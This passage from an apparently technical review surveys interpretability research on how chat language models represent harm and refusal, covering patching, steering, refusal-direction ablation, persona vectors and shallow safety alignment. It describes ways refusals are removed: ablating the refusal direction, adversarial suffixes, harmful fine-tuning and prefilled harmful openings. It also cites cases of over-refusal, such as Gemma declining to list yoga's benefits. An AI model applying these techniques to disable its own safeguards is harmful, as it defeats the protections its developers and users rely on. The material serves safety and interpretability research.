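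Most of the effect at the bracket token came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Patching six heads was roughly enough to induce a refusal, and doubling their contribution made the refusal explicit. Four of the six also appeared under every other prompt template the researchers tried. But when the researchers changed the six heads to try to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, it still refused strongly, so it could also produce a refusal without them.

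### Tracing refusal across the prompt

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang et al., ICML 2026) mapped both layers and tokens in more recent models. The study began with one pair of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, a question about how to make a bomb and the same question about a cake. The researchers copied activations from the bomb run into the cake run, at one token position and three consecutive layers at a time. Patching several layers helps because, after a change at a single layer, attention at the next layer brings in information from the surrounding cake tokens again and starts to undo the change.

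The study scored each patch by the cross-entropy loss of the phrase "I'm sorry", which falls as the model gives the phrase more probability, and by whether the model went on to write a full refusal. Some patches produced a low loss but no refusal, because the model started with "I'm" and continued with "happy". A measure based only on the first token would have counted these cases as successes.

Patches on the words before "cake" had no effect, because causal masking prevents later words from influencing them. Patches on the changed word itself worked from the early layers onwards. Patches on the question mark did almost nothing in the early layers and had their strongest effect in the middle layers. Since "?" is the same token in both prompts, the difference must have reached it through attention. The effect faded over the template tokens that followed and partly recovered at the last position.

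Hu and colleagues repeated the tracing on 40 pairs of prompts, covering various kinds of harm and sentence, to check that the result was not specific to bombs and cakes. They aligned the prompts at the harmful word and calculated, for each layer and relative position, the share of pairs in which a patch triggered a refusal. The peak was again in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The most effective layer was deeper at positions further from that word, which produced a diagonal band on the map. We would expect this band if attention passes the signal to later tokens while the residual stream carries it to deeper layers.

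The study then compared patching the token immediately after the harmful word with patching the last token of the prompt, using 160 pairs in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In the Llama model, with three layers and one token patched, the token after the harmful word triggered a refusal in more than 60% of cases at its best layer, against about 30% for the last token. The earlier position also triggered more refusals when the patch was three tokens wide. With six tokens, the last position caught up and did slightly better in the Qwen model. Hu and colleagues point out that the prompts were short, so the last six tokens usually included the token after the harmful word.

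They conclude that the model forms its refusal mid-sentence and that the end of the prompt carries a weaker version of it. Their ranking of the positions is well supported, but this conclusion is less certain. A vector patched in at the question mark can influence every later template token as well as the answer, while one patched in at the last template token can influence only the answer. The earlier patch may have a larger effect because it reaches more of the network, even if its signal is no stronger. The same asymmetry could explain why some answers start with "I'm" but then offer to help. A late patch at the last position can change the first word, but the model predicts the next word from a context that is still almost entirely about cake.

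In short prompts such as "How to make a bomb?", the token after the harmful word is also the last instruction token, so a strong effect there could come from either the harmful word or the end of the user's text. Hu and colleagues also traced three requests in Qwen2.5-7B, including one about a neighbour's Wi-Fi in which the harmful verb came well before the end. The effect started at the harmful word and spread to the tokens after it. This suggests that the harmful word causes the effect, though three prompts are too few to be sure.

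In other studies, the strongest effects come later in both the prompt and the network. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) patched layers 51 to 54 of a 64-layer Qwen model. Patching only the punctuation mark removed none of seven refusals, patching only the final position removed four, and patching every position from the punctuation mark to the end removed all seven. This is compatible with the diagonal band, since the signal would already have moved towards the end of the prompt by such deep layers. Nguyen and colleagues patched each layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models using 256 pairs of prompts, and the effects peaked in late layers in every model. A late peak is weak evidence that a model decides late, because any patch that includes the final position tends to have its largest effect in late layers, where it comes closer to copying the answer outright.

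### Attention heads and MLPs

A patch on the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position. Patching one attention head or MLP tests what that component adds.

Patching a single attention head has reversed few refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied over-refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, such as refusing to translate a sentence because it is about poison gas. At the final token, they copied one head's output from a run where the model answered into a run where it refused. The three most effective heads, all in layers 29 and 30, each reversed 3 of 49 over-refusals. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests.

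Even the three reversals out of 49 (6%) may be partly noise. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their Gemma models twice with the same settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (about 7%) went from refusal to an answer. Maskey and colleagues conclude that many late components together produce refusals, and they describe their patching results as indicative rather than precise. Their experiment also tested heads only at the final token, so it would have missed a head that passes on a harm signal at the question mark or at a template token like Llama-2's bracket.

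Which components matter also depends on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained the same base models to refuse in three ways: imitating example answers, imitating answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on plain examples, an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal (normalised effect −0.33). After training with reasoning, an MLP in layer 31 dominated (+0.90). In Gemma-2-9B trained on plain examples or by preference optimisation, the effect was spread fairly evenly across all the components tested, and their ranking changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. In Qwen3-8B, MLPs dominated under all three methods. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also points to MLPs, mainly in layers 8 to 11. However, it moved weights between models, which can show where training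 stored the behaviour but not how the network computes it.

The most informative component experiment tests attention and MLPs together. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, first measured what each module adds to the stream in 18 chat models. Harm was easier to read from the attention outputs, especially in early layers. For refusal, they applied the logit lens just before and just after each MLP and took the change in the margin between refusal and compliance words,

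$$W^{(l)} = G\big(x^{(l+1)}\big) - G\big(\tilde{x}^{(l)}\big),$$

with the same calculation for attention. In all 18 models, MLPs did more than attention to raise this margin for harmful requests relative to harmless ones, mostly near the end of the network.

So far this is a lens result with the usual weaknesses of a lens. The causal test used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. At the last position before the answer, Weng and colleagues replaced the attention outputs in a group of middle layers with those from the other prompt. They then either let the later layers respond as they normally would, or forced a group of later MLPs to produce the same outputs as in the unaltered run. If the attention patch affected refusal through those MLPs, holding them fixed should cancel it. The share cancelled is

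$$\frac{S_{\text{attention patched}} - S_{\text{attention patched, MLPs restored}}}{S_{\text{attention patched}} - S_{\text{unaltered}}},$$

where $S$ is the final margin. If the margin rose from −4 to +1 under the attention patch and fell back to −2.5 when the MLPs were restored, the share would be 3.5 out of 5, or 70%.

In the experiment it was 64% for Llama-3.1-8B, 65% for Qwen3-8B and 82% for Gemma4-12B when the patches came from harmful prompts. The written answers changed too. This is how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model refused with its reasoning mode off:

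| Model | Unaltered | Attention patched | Attention patched, later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, attention outputs from harmful prompts can cause refusals of harmless ones, largely through later MLPs. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the attention patch did not change the number of refusals, and restoring the MLPs cancelled only 19% of the shift in the margin. The patches also barely changed the written answers of the three models that Weng and colleagues tested in reasoning mode, probably because by then the model has written a chain of thought about a harmless request, which later tokens can still attend to.

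Restoring any later component might have reduced the effect, so Weng and colleagues ran two controls. First, they restored either the MLPs or the attention outputs at the same depth, on 50 pairs they had not used to choose the layers. Restoring the MLPs cancelled between 27% and 83% of the effect, depending on the model. Restoring the attention outputs cancelled at most 19%, and in two models made the effect larger, so the type of component matters. Second, they restored randomly chosen MLPs from the later layers. In Qwen3-8B this cancelled 30% of the effect of patches from harmful prompts, less than half as much as restoring the selected layers did. In Gemma4-12B it cancelled 74%, compared with 82% for the selected layers, so the choice of layers made little difference in that model.

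These results fit a process spread across layers and tokens better than one located at a single site. Information about harm forms around the harmful words, attention carries it towards the end of the prompt, and several late MLPs turn it into a preference for refusal words. A patch that replaces enough of the activations involved at one depth can cause a refusal, but patching a single head usually replaces too few of them.

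### Features that cause refusal

Heads and MLPs each do many jobs, so patching one can move several kinds of information together. To make finer changes, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as violence or drugs, and researchers can change a single feature without changing the rest of the activation.

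Yeo and colleagues used such features to test whether signals of harm cause signals of refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for influential features in seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features that were influential in every category as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features. They then set the harm features to negative values and measured how far the refusal features fell on the template tokens at the end of the prompt.

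Changing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing a far larger set of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability of "I", which usually opens a refusal in these models, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 when the random features were changed. So harm features help activate refusal features. Steering experiments can test the distinction between the two without relying on a dictionary of learned features.

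However, about half of the refusal signal survived. The search may have missed some harm features, since it kept only a few and started from those that resembled the refusal direction. The refusal features may also have other inputs. And forcing a feature to a negative value puts it in a state it does not reach by itself, so the 48% and 51% measure the effect of a strong intervention, not how much harm features contribute in an ordinary run.

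### Sufficient, necessary and merely disruptive

If patching a copied state into a model makes it refuse to discuss cake, that state is sufficient to cause a refusal but may not be necessary for one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their tracing results, including those for the token after the harmful word.

Patching from harmless prompts into harmful ones is a better test of what the model normally relies on, and it tends to produce smaller effects. When Weng and colleagues patched attention outputs this way, the number of harmful requests answered rose from 4 to 22 in Gemma4-12B, from 7 to 16 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. Patching from harmful prompts into harmless ones had added 44, 28 and 13 refusals, respectively. Causing a refusal was easier than removing one in these models, which would make sense if several signals can each trigger a refusal.

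Backup routes can also become active during the experiment. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found features that were inactive on a harmful prompt until the researchers removed other features, and that then kept the refusal going. Llama-2's six heads may therefore still have contributed to refusals in normal runs, even though intervening on them failed to stop refusals.

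Removing many components at once can stop refusals simply by breaking the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that no single attention head or layer it tested was necessary for refusal, and that broad removal turned answers to both harmless and harmful requests into garbage. Patching in activations from a matched harmless run is a better test than deletion because it replaces the removed state with a working one. If the model then stops refusing and writes a coherent answer, damage is an unlikely explanation.

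Patches that induce refusal need a similar control. A patch may disrupt the model enough to make it apologise, and a first-token measure would count the apology as a refusal. Copying vectors from one harmless run into another, such as from a request about pie into one about cake, disturbs the model without adding harm. If this also produces apologies, the disturbance is causing them. Hu and colleagues use the words before the harmful one as a control, but the vectors for those words are identical in both runs, so patching them disturbs nothing and only confirms that the software works.

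Finally, the choice of prompts limits what patching can find. "Bomb" and "cake" differ in topic as well as in harm, so a patch may carry information about the topic too. The pair also puts all the danger into one noun, so a map of the patching effects is bound to start there. In many real requests, no single word is harmful. The forging pair is somewhat closer to these because "signature" is harmless until the network combines it with "forge", and patching could help locate where that happens. Patching between two wordings of the same request would keep the topic fixed and could locate a difference that comes from the wording alone.

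## Steering and ablation: recognising harm and refusing as separate signals

Patching can copy information about a request's topic as well as its harmfulness. Steering and directional ablation are more selective because they change only the part of an activation that lies along one chosen direction. Researchers can compare directions to test whether the model has separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing.

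### From two averages to a direction

Most researchers find a direction by taking a difference in means. They run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average each group's activations at one layer and token position, and subtract. With $h(x)$ for the activation on request $x$, and $H$ and $B$ for the harmful and harmless sets,

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

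The vector $\hat r$ points the same way as $r$ but has length 1. With $\alpha$ for the strength of steering, steering and directional ablation turn an activation $h$ into

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha r, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers, and that the two harmful requests average (4, 5) and the two harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

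| Request | $h$ | Component along $\hat r$ | After adding $r$ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a signature | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (8, 9) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Pick a neighbour's lock | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (6, 9) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Forge a path through snow | (0, 2) | 1.6 | (3, 6) | (−0.96, 0.72) |
| Forge a horseshoe | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (5, 4) | (1.28, −0.96) |

Suppose the model refuses whenever the component along $\hat r$ exceeds 4. Adding $r$ raises the horseshoe request's component to 6.2, so the model would refuse it. Ablation would make the model answer all four requests.

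Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by whatever amount brings its component along the ablated direction to zero. Harmless requests average 1.4 along that direction, so ablation changes their activations too, which can have side effects.

The angle between two directions determines how much a change along one also changes the component along the other. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, adding a vector of length 5 along one direction changes the component along the other by 0.5. This holds at the layer of the intervention, but later layers may still convert one signal into the other.

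### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues used these tools on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and every post-instruction token. The smaller Llama 3 model has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. They then tested the candidates on separate requests and chose the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, with little change to other behaviour.

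Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the chosen direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models wrote unsafe answers. Adding the vector at its original layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Later work extended the result. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from requests in one language also works in others. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used a single rotation to transfer the refusal direction from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, where it still controlled refusal.

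The "single direction" that Arditi and colleagues identify may not be the only one that works. They call their work an existence proof, and choosing the best of many candidates does not rule out others. They use the name "refusal direction" only as a functional description, since the vector might represent harm or danger. Their method compares harmful requests, which the model mostly refuses, with harmless ones, which it mostly answers, so it has the same difficulty as a probe in telling harm from refusal.

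The researchers ablated the direction in every layer and at every token, including those in the answer, so the experiment also doesn't show where in the forward pass the model decides to refuse.

The same study also examined an adversarial suffix, a machine-generated string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that gets a model to answer a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests had a strong component along the refusal direction at the last prompt token. Appending a random string of the same length left this component strong, but appending the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

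This was one suffix in one small model, and it leaves open whether the model no longer recognised the harm or recognised it but did not refuse. Arditi and colleagues note that an earlier study by Zou and others found a representation of harmfulness that such suffixes hardly changed. The two findings conflict if harm and refusal are the same signal, but not if they are separate.

### Harm in the request, refusal in the template

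Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested for separate signals by comparing the last instruction token with the last post-instruction token, where the model is about to answer.

Zhao and colleagues chose these positions after noticing that the template affects refusal. In their example, a model may stop refusing a harmful request once they remove the marker that closes the user's instruction. The wording of the request is unchanged, so the post-instruction tokens must contribute to the refusal. But this is weak evidence that the model computes refusal at those tokens, because a model without its usual template may continue the user's text instead of answering it.

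Their main analysis used four kinds of request: harmful requests the model refused, harmless requests it answered, harmful requests it answered, and harmless requests it refused. The model behaved as intended on the first two kinds, and their activations formed two reference clusters. It misjudged the other two kinds, so harmfulness and refusal did not coincide. The researchers then checked which cluster the activations from these misjudged requests were closer to.

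| Request and response | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later grouped by whether the model refused. Among the neighbouring positions that Zhao and colleagues examined, only the last instruction token showed the grouping by harm. Harmful requests that the model answered still grouped with other harmful requests there, so in this sense the model had represented them as harmful and answered anyway.

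They applied the same comparison to prompts that use known techniques to get past refusals. At the last post-instruction token, these prompts generally fell on the answered side. At the last instruction token, some kinds still fell clearly on the harmful side, so the model recognised the harm in those prompts but failed to refuse. For other kinds, the harm signal was weaker too. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks suppress both signals before the answer begins, and presents a training method that makes the two signals move together.

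Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm clusters into a classifier called Latent Guard. On persuasion prompts, it was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard may have misclassified the other quarter because Qwen2 did not represent those requests as harmful, or because the clusters did not accurately capture how Qwen2 represented them. When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal stayed largely the same.

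However, the last instruction token is an awkward place to measure harm because it differs between requests. It may be a question mark, a full stop or a noun, and a difference in means, like a probe, can pick up these differences along with the harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked this in models from 75 pretraining runs by measuring how far each request lay along the harmfulness direction. In 71 of the runs, the token that ended the request explained these measurements.

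Some signal remained after the researchers subtracted the average for each final token. The harm readings of models trained on the same data had a mean correlation of 0.74, about as high as for the refusal direction. But a comparison between two wordings of a request should keep the final token the same, or the harm reading may change for reasons unrelated to harm.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues steered models with a harmfulness direction, computed as the difference between the two clusters at the last instruction token. Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models then refused harmless requests, as they did when steered with the refusal direction. But the two directions are far apart, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

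A low cosine alone is modest evidence that the two signals are separate, because the vectors come from different token positions, where activations differ in many other ways. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction taken at a later token, but 0.98 with one taken at the same instruction token from overlapping sets of requests. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing layer by layer in a multilingual model, and still finds that the change accompanying refusal is almost at right angles to the harm direction.

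Because both directions cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite words. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A stronger signal of harm should now produce an affirmative word, while a general push towards refusing should produce a negative one. Their examples work out as follows:

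| Request | Reply without steering | Reply after steering along the harmfulness direction | Reply after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction passes the test in both rows. If it only triggered refusal, adding it could not have changed "No" to "Certainly". A vector that encoded only how requests end would also be unlikely to cause that change.

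The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. The reply about the cake was already "No", so a vector that makes "No" more likely would leave it unchanged whether or not the vector also affected the model's judgment of harm. In the row about the bomb, the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, this means that pushing the model to refuse made it judge a bomb harmless. Zhao and colleagues more plausibly suggest that the refusal direction directly triggers words that express refusal.

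A commenter called jamies on the forum LessWrong objected to how the study used the word "refusal". The ordinary steering experiments counted replies with phrases such as "Sorry" as refusals, while the reply inversion test seemed to count replies of "No". But a model that says "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. If steering mostly produced "No", jamies argued, then the refusal direction had not caused a refusal, which would undermine the claim that it controls refusing.

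Jiachen Zhao, the study's first author, confirmed that the refusal rate in this test was the rate of "No", because the prompt allowed only two replies and the researchers wanted the two directions to have opposite effects. Zhao accepted that the direction may not produce a true refusal in jamies's sense. He said that training teaches a model to use certain words to refuse, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to output them. Jamies then asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between "No" and "Certainly". Zhao answered that the model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes still replies with something like "No".

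The objection is fair, but it casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the evidence for two signals. That evidence comes mainly from the harmfulness direction, which produced "Certainly". It remains unclear whether a model represents declining to answer or only the words that usually express it, and a test with two permitted replies can't settle this.

If adding the refusal direction doesn't change whether a model represents a request as harmful, Gemma should have refused the yoga request without representing yoga as dangerous, yet its refusal cited danger. Gemma may have generated that reason afterwards to fit a refusal it had already begun. Alternatively, the direction that Arditi and colleagues selected for Gemma may also have encoded some information about harm.

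Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal length, and the replies even moved towards "safe". The causal claim therefore holds only in Qwen, for a third of the judgments.

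Ablation also shows differences between models. Removing the refusal direction left OLMo-3's moral judgments almost unchanged, but reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's from 75% to about 60%. Removing random directions left Llama's accuracy near 75%. Judging and refusing share more computation in Llama than in OLMo, even though their directions are almost at right angles in both models.

### When a refusal signal fails to take effect

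If harm and refusal are separate signals, there should be a commitment point after which removing the harm no longer weakens the refusal. Reblitz-Richardson looked for this point by swapping activations between matched requests and measuring the change along the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content weakened the refusal signal below layer 15 but not at layer 16, where inserting harmful content strengthened it. This puts Llama's commitment point for harm around the middle of its 32 layers. In OLMo-3, removing harmful content still weakened the refusal signal at the corresponding layer.

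A refusal signal that no longer depends on harm can still fail to produce a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) combined the refusal direction with a direction for a compliant persona. The persona direction is the difference between a model's mean activations when it is instructed to be compliant and when it is instructed to be the opposite. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests and sorted the responses into refusals, answers and incoherent text.

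These are the results for Llama, in per cent. Every row after the first includes the persona vector, added at layer 20:

| Intervention | Refused | Answered | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Persona vector only | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
| Persona component removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 |
| Persona component removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Persona component removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
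| Persona component removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Random component removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 |
| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 |

The persona vector cut the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the responses were incoherent, so the model complied far less often than that drop suggests. In Qwen, the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

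Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal and that late layers determine whether it reaches the output. Their main evidence is that the rate returned to 96.8% when they removed the persona component at layer 20. But they had just added the vector at that same layer, so the removal largely cancelled their own intervention before any later layer could use it, and a return to nearly the original rate was to be expected. Removal at layer 18 was also bound to fail, because the vector enters the stream only at layer 20.

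Removing the persona component at layer 22, after two layers had processed the altered stream, brought refusals back to 85.9%, while removing a random component there had no effect. The refusal must therefore still have been recoverable at that depth. Removing the persona component at layer 24 restored only about half of the refusals, so part of the persona's effect had probably spread to other components of the activations by then.

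Zhong and Li also cite as evidence the two attempts to add the refusal direction, which failed at layer 14 and partly succeeded in later layers. But the early addition seems to have caused a problem of its own, since almost all the responses counted as answers in that condition contained next to no harmful information. When the researchers combined it with removal of the persona component at layer 22, Llama refused only 31.9% of requests, compared with 85.9% for the removal alone. Because the early addition made refusals rarer in this comparison, it is a poor test of whether late layers block them.

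A simpler explanation, that the persona vector points partly against the refusal direction and cancels it, also needs to be ruled out. The cosine between them was −0.18 in Llama, which Zhong and Li consider too small to explain the effect. However, they added a vector three times as long as their reference vector, so its component against refusal was $3 \times 0.18 = 0.54$ of the reference length in Llama and about 0.84 in Qwen, where the cosine was −0.28. Whether that is enough to cancel a refusal depends on the strength of the original signal. Repeating the experiment with the refusal component removed from the persona vector would answer the question.

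Even with these reservations, the study suggests that the decision can be settled with respect to harm at the layer 16 commitment point and still be changed through another signal. In the same Llama model, an intervention four layers later prevented nearly all refusals.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also directly challenge the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They looked for vectors that steadily raise the probability of refusal as more of the vector is added, and whose ablation stops refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones intact.

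In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, many vectors qualified. The researchers found whole cones of them, of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. A cone consists of all the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. In two dimensions, with $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the cone is the quadrant where neither number is negative. The earlier vector (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it. A difference in means would return that one vector and give no hint of the others.

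Vectors at right angles can still depend on each other, because ablating one may change how strongly later layers write the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter criterion: intervening on either direction must not change the other, even through later layers. Several refusal directions met this criterion, which is better evidence of distinct mechanisms than low cosine similarity.

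Optimised directions also had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating an optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction apparently captured something besides refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted 11 directions from requests that models refuse for different reasons, including hate speech, help with crimes, missing information, and tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero.

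Yet steering with any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on refusal. On a balanced set of 200 prompts, each direction raised Gemma's refusal rate to at least 92% on requests it should refuse and 93% on requests it should answer. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B behaved similarly in most cases, though the direction for incomplete questions had little or no effect on Qwen at the strength reported. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it is not human, another that the request was illegal, and another that it did not understand.

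Joad and colleagues describe this as one control over whether the model refuses. Refusal rates near 100% are not enough to establish that, since any two vectors that make a model refuse everything will look alike. Better evidence is that, as the researchers increased the steering strength, correct refusals and over-refusals rose together in much the same proportion for every vector.

The directions also differed in their effects when ablated. Joad and colleagues measured the share of refusals of harmful prompts that became non-refusals. In Gemma, ablating any one of the 11 directions changed between 0% and 14% of refusals, while ablating a direction calculated from a mixture of all the categories changed 81%. The mixed direction also changed the most refusals in Qwen (87%) and Llama (70%), although two single directions in Qwen changed more than half.

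The paper reports that ablating the direction for general safety refusals made refusals collapse on safety prompts, but changed only 2% of refusals in Gemma and 14% in Llama on the pooled prompts. These findings are hard to reconcile because six of the 11 categories concern safety or content policy.

Simple geometry explains the general difference between steering and ablation. Suppose that later layers respond to one shared direction $u$, and that a direction taken from one category of request has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Adding the category's vector moves the activation along $u$ at half strength, and doubling the vector makes up for this. Ablation can't be scaled up in this way, because it already removes the activation's whole component along the ablated direction. Ablating the category's direction therefore leaves $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$ of a signal along $u$. A direction taken from a mixture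 of categories lies closer to $u$, because the separate topics average out, so ablating it removes much more of the signal.

The cones are also compatible with a single control. Suppose later layers add two independent signals and produce a refusal when the total exceeds 4. A harmful request produces 3 on each signal, and a harmless request produces 0. Ablating either signal on a harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model answers. Adding 5 to either signal on a harmless request makes the model refuse. Each direction would pass both tests that Arditi and colleagues used, although neither would be the only direction that does.

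Joad and colleagues' analysis of learned features suggests a similar arrangement. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and a longer list of features was tied to particular topics or styles. But the shared set does not account for every refusal. When they ablated the general safety direction, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

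## Evidence from the answer: first tokens and later reversals

A chat model may help after opening with "I can't help with that", or stop after it has started to help. How strongly the opening affects the rest of the answer depends on how safety training changed the model's predictions for later tokens.

### The few-tokens-deep claim

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer. They called this shallow safety alignment.

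They began with how uniform refusals are. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers then took base models, which had no safety training, and fixed the first words of their answers. These are the percentages of answers that GPT-4, acting as judge, found harmful:

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
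|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A base model can already finish a refusal once it has the opening, because it has learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what was asked. Safety training can therefore make the whole answer look safe just by raising the probability of that opening.

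To find out whether developers' training had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models one position at a time. Both models processed the same harmful answer, which a third model had written. At each position $k$, with $x$ for the request and $y_{<k}$ for the answer so far, the researchers computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

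$$D_k = \sum_{t} p_{\text{chat}}(t\mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(t\mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(t\mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose the base model gives refusal words a probability of 0.1 at the first token, and the chat model gives them 0.95. If we treat "refusal word" and "anything else" as the only two outcomes, the divergence is about 2.0. If the probabilities thirty tokens into the harmful answer are 0.10 and 0.12, it is about 0.002.

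In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Write the probability of a harmful answer $h$ as

$$p(h\mid x) = p(h_1\mid x)\; p(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1).$$

Training can reduce the product to zero by reducing the first factor to zero while leaving the second at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer when it writes the first token itself, but it is certain to complete the answer if that token is already there.

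Two further experiments tested this by changing the training. In the first, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on artificial examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. This increased the divergence at later positions. When started 5 to 40 tokens into a harmful answer, the original model produced harmful text in 42 to 57% of cases, compared with 3 to 5% for the retrained model. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, which normally removes its refusals, but added a penalty that kept the first five answer tokens close to their original probabilities and barely constrained the rest. The model then gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This result is hard to explain unless the refusals depended mainly on those five tokens.

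However, the divergence measures only output probabilities. If a chat model's activations encoded the harm at token 30 but its later layers didn't use that information, the model would score the same as one that didn't encode the harm at all.

### Why training favours the opening

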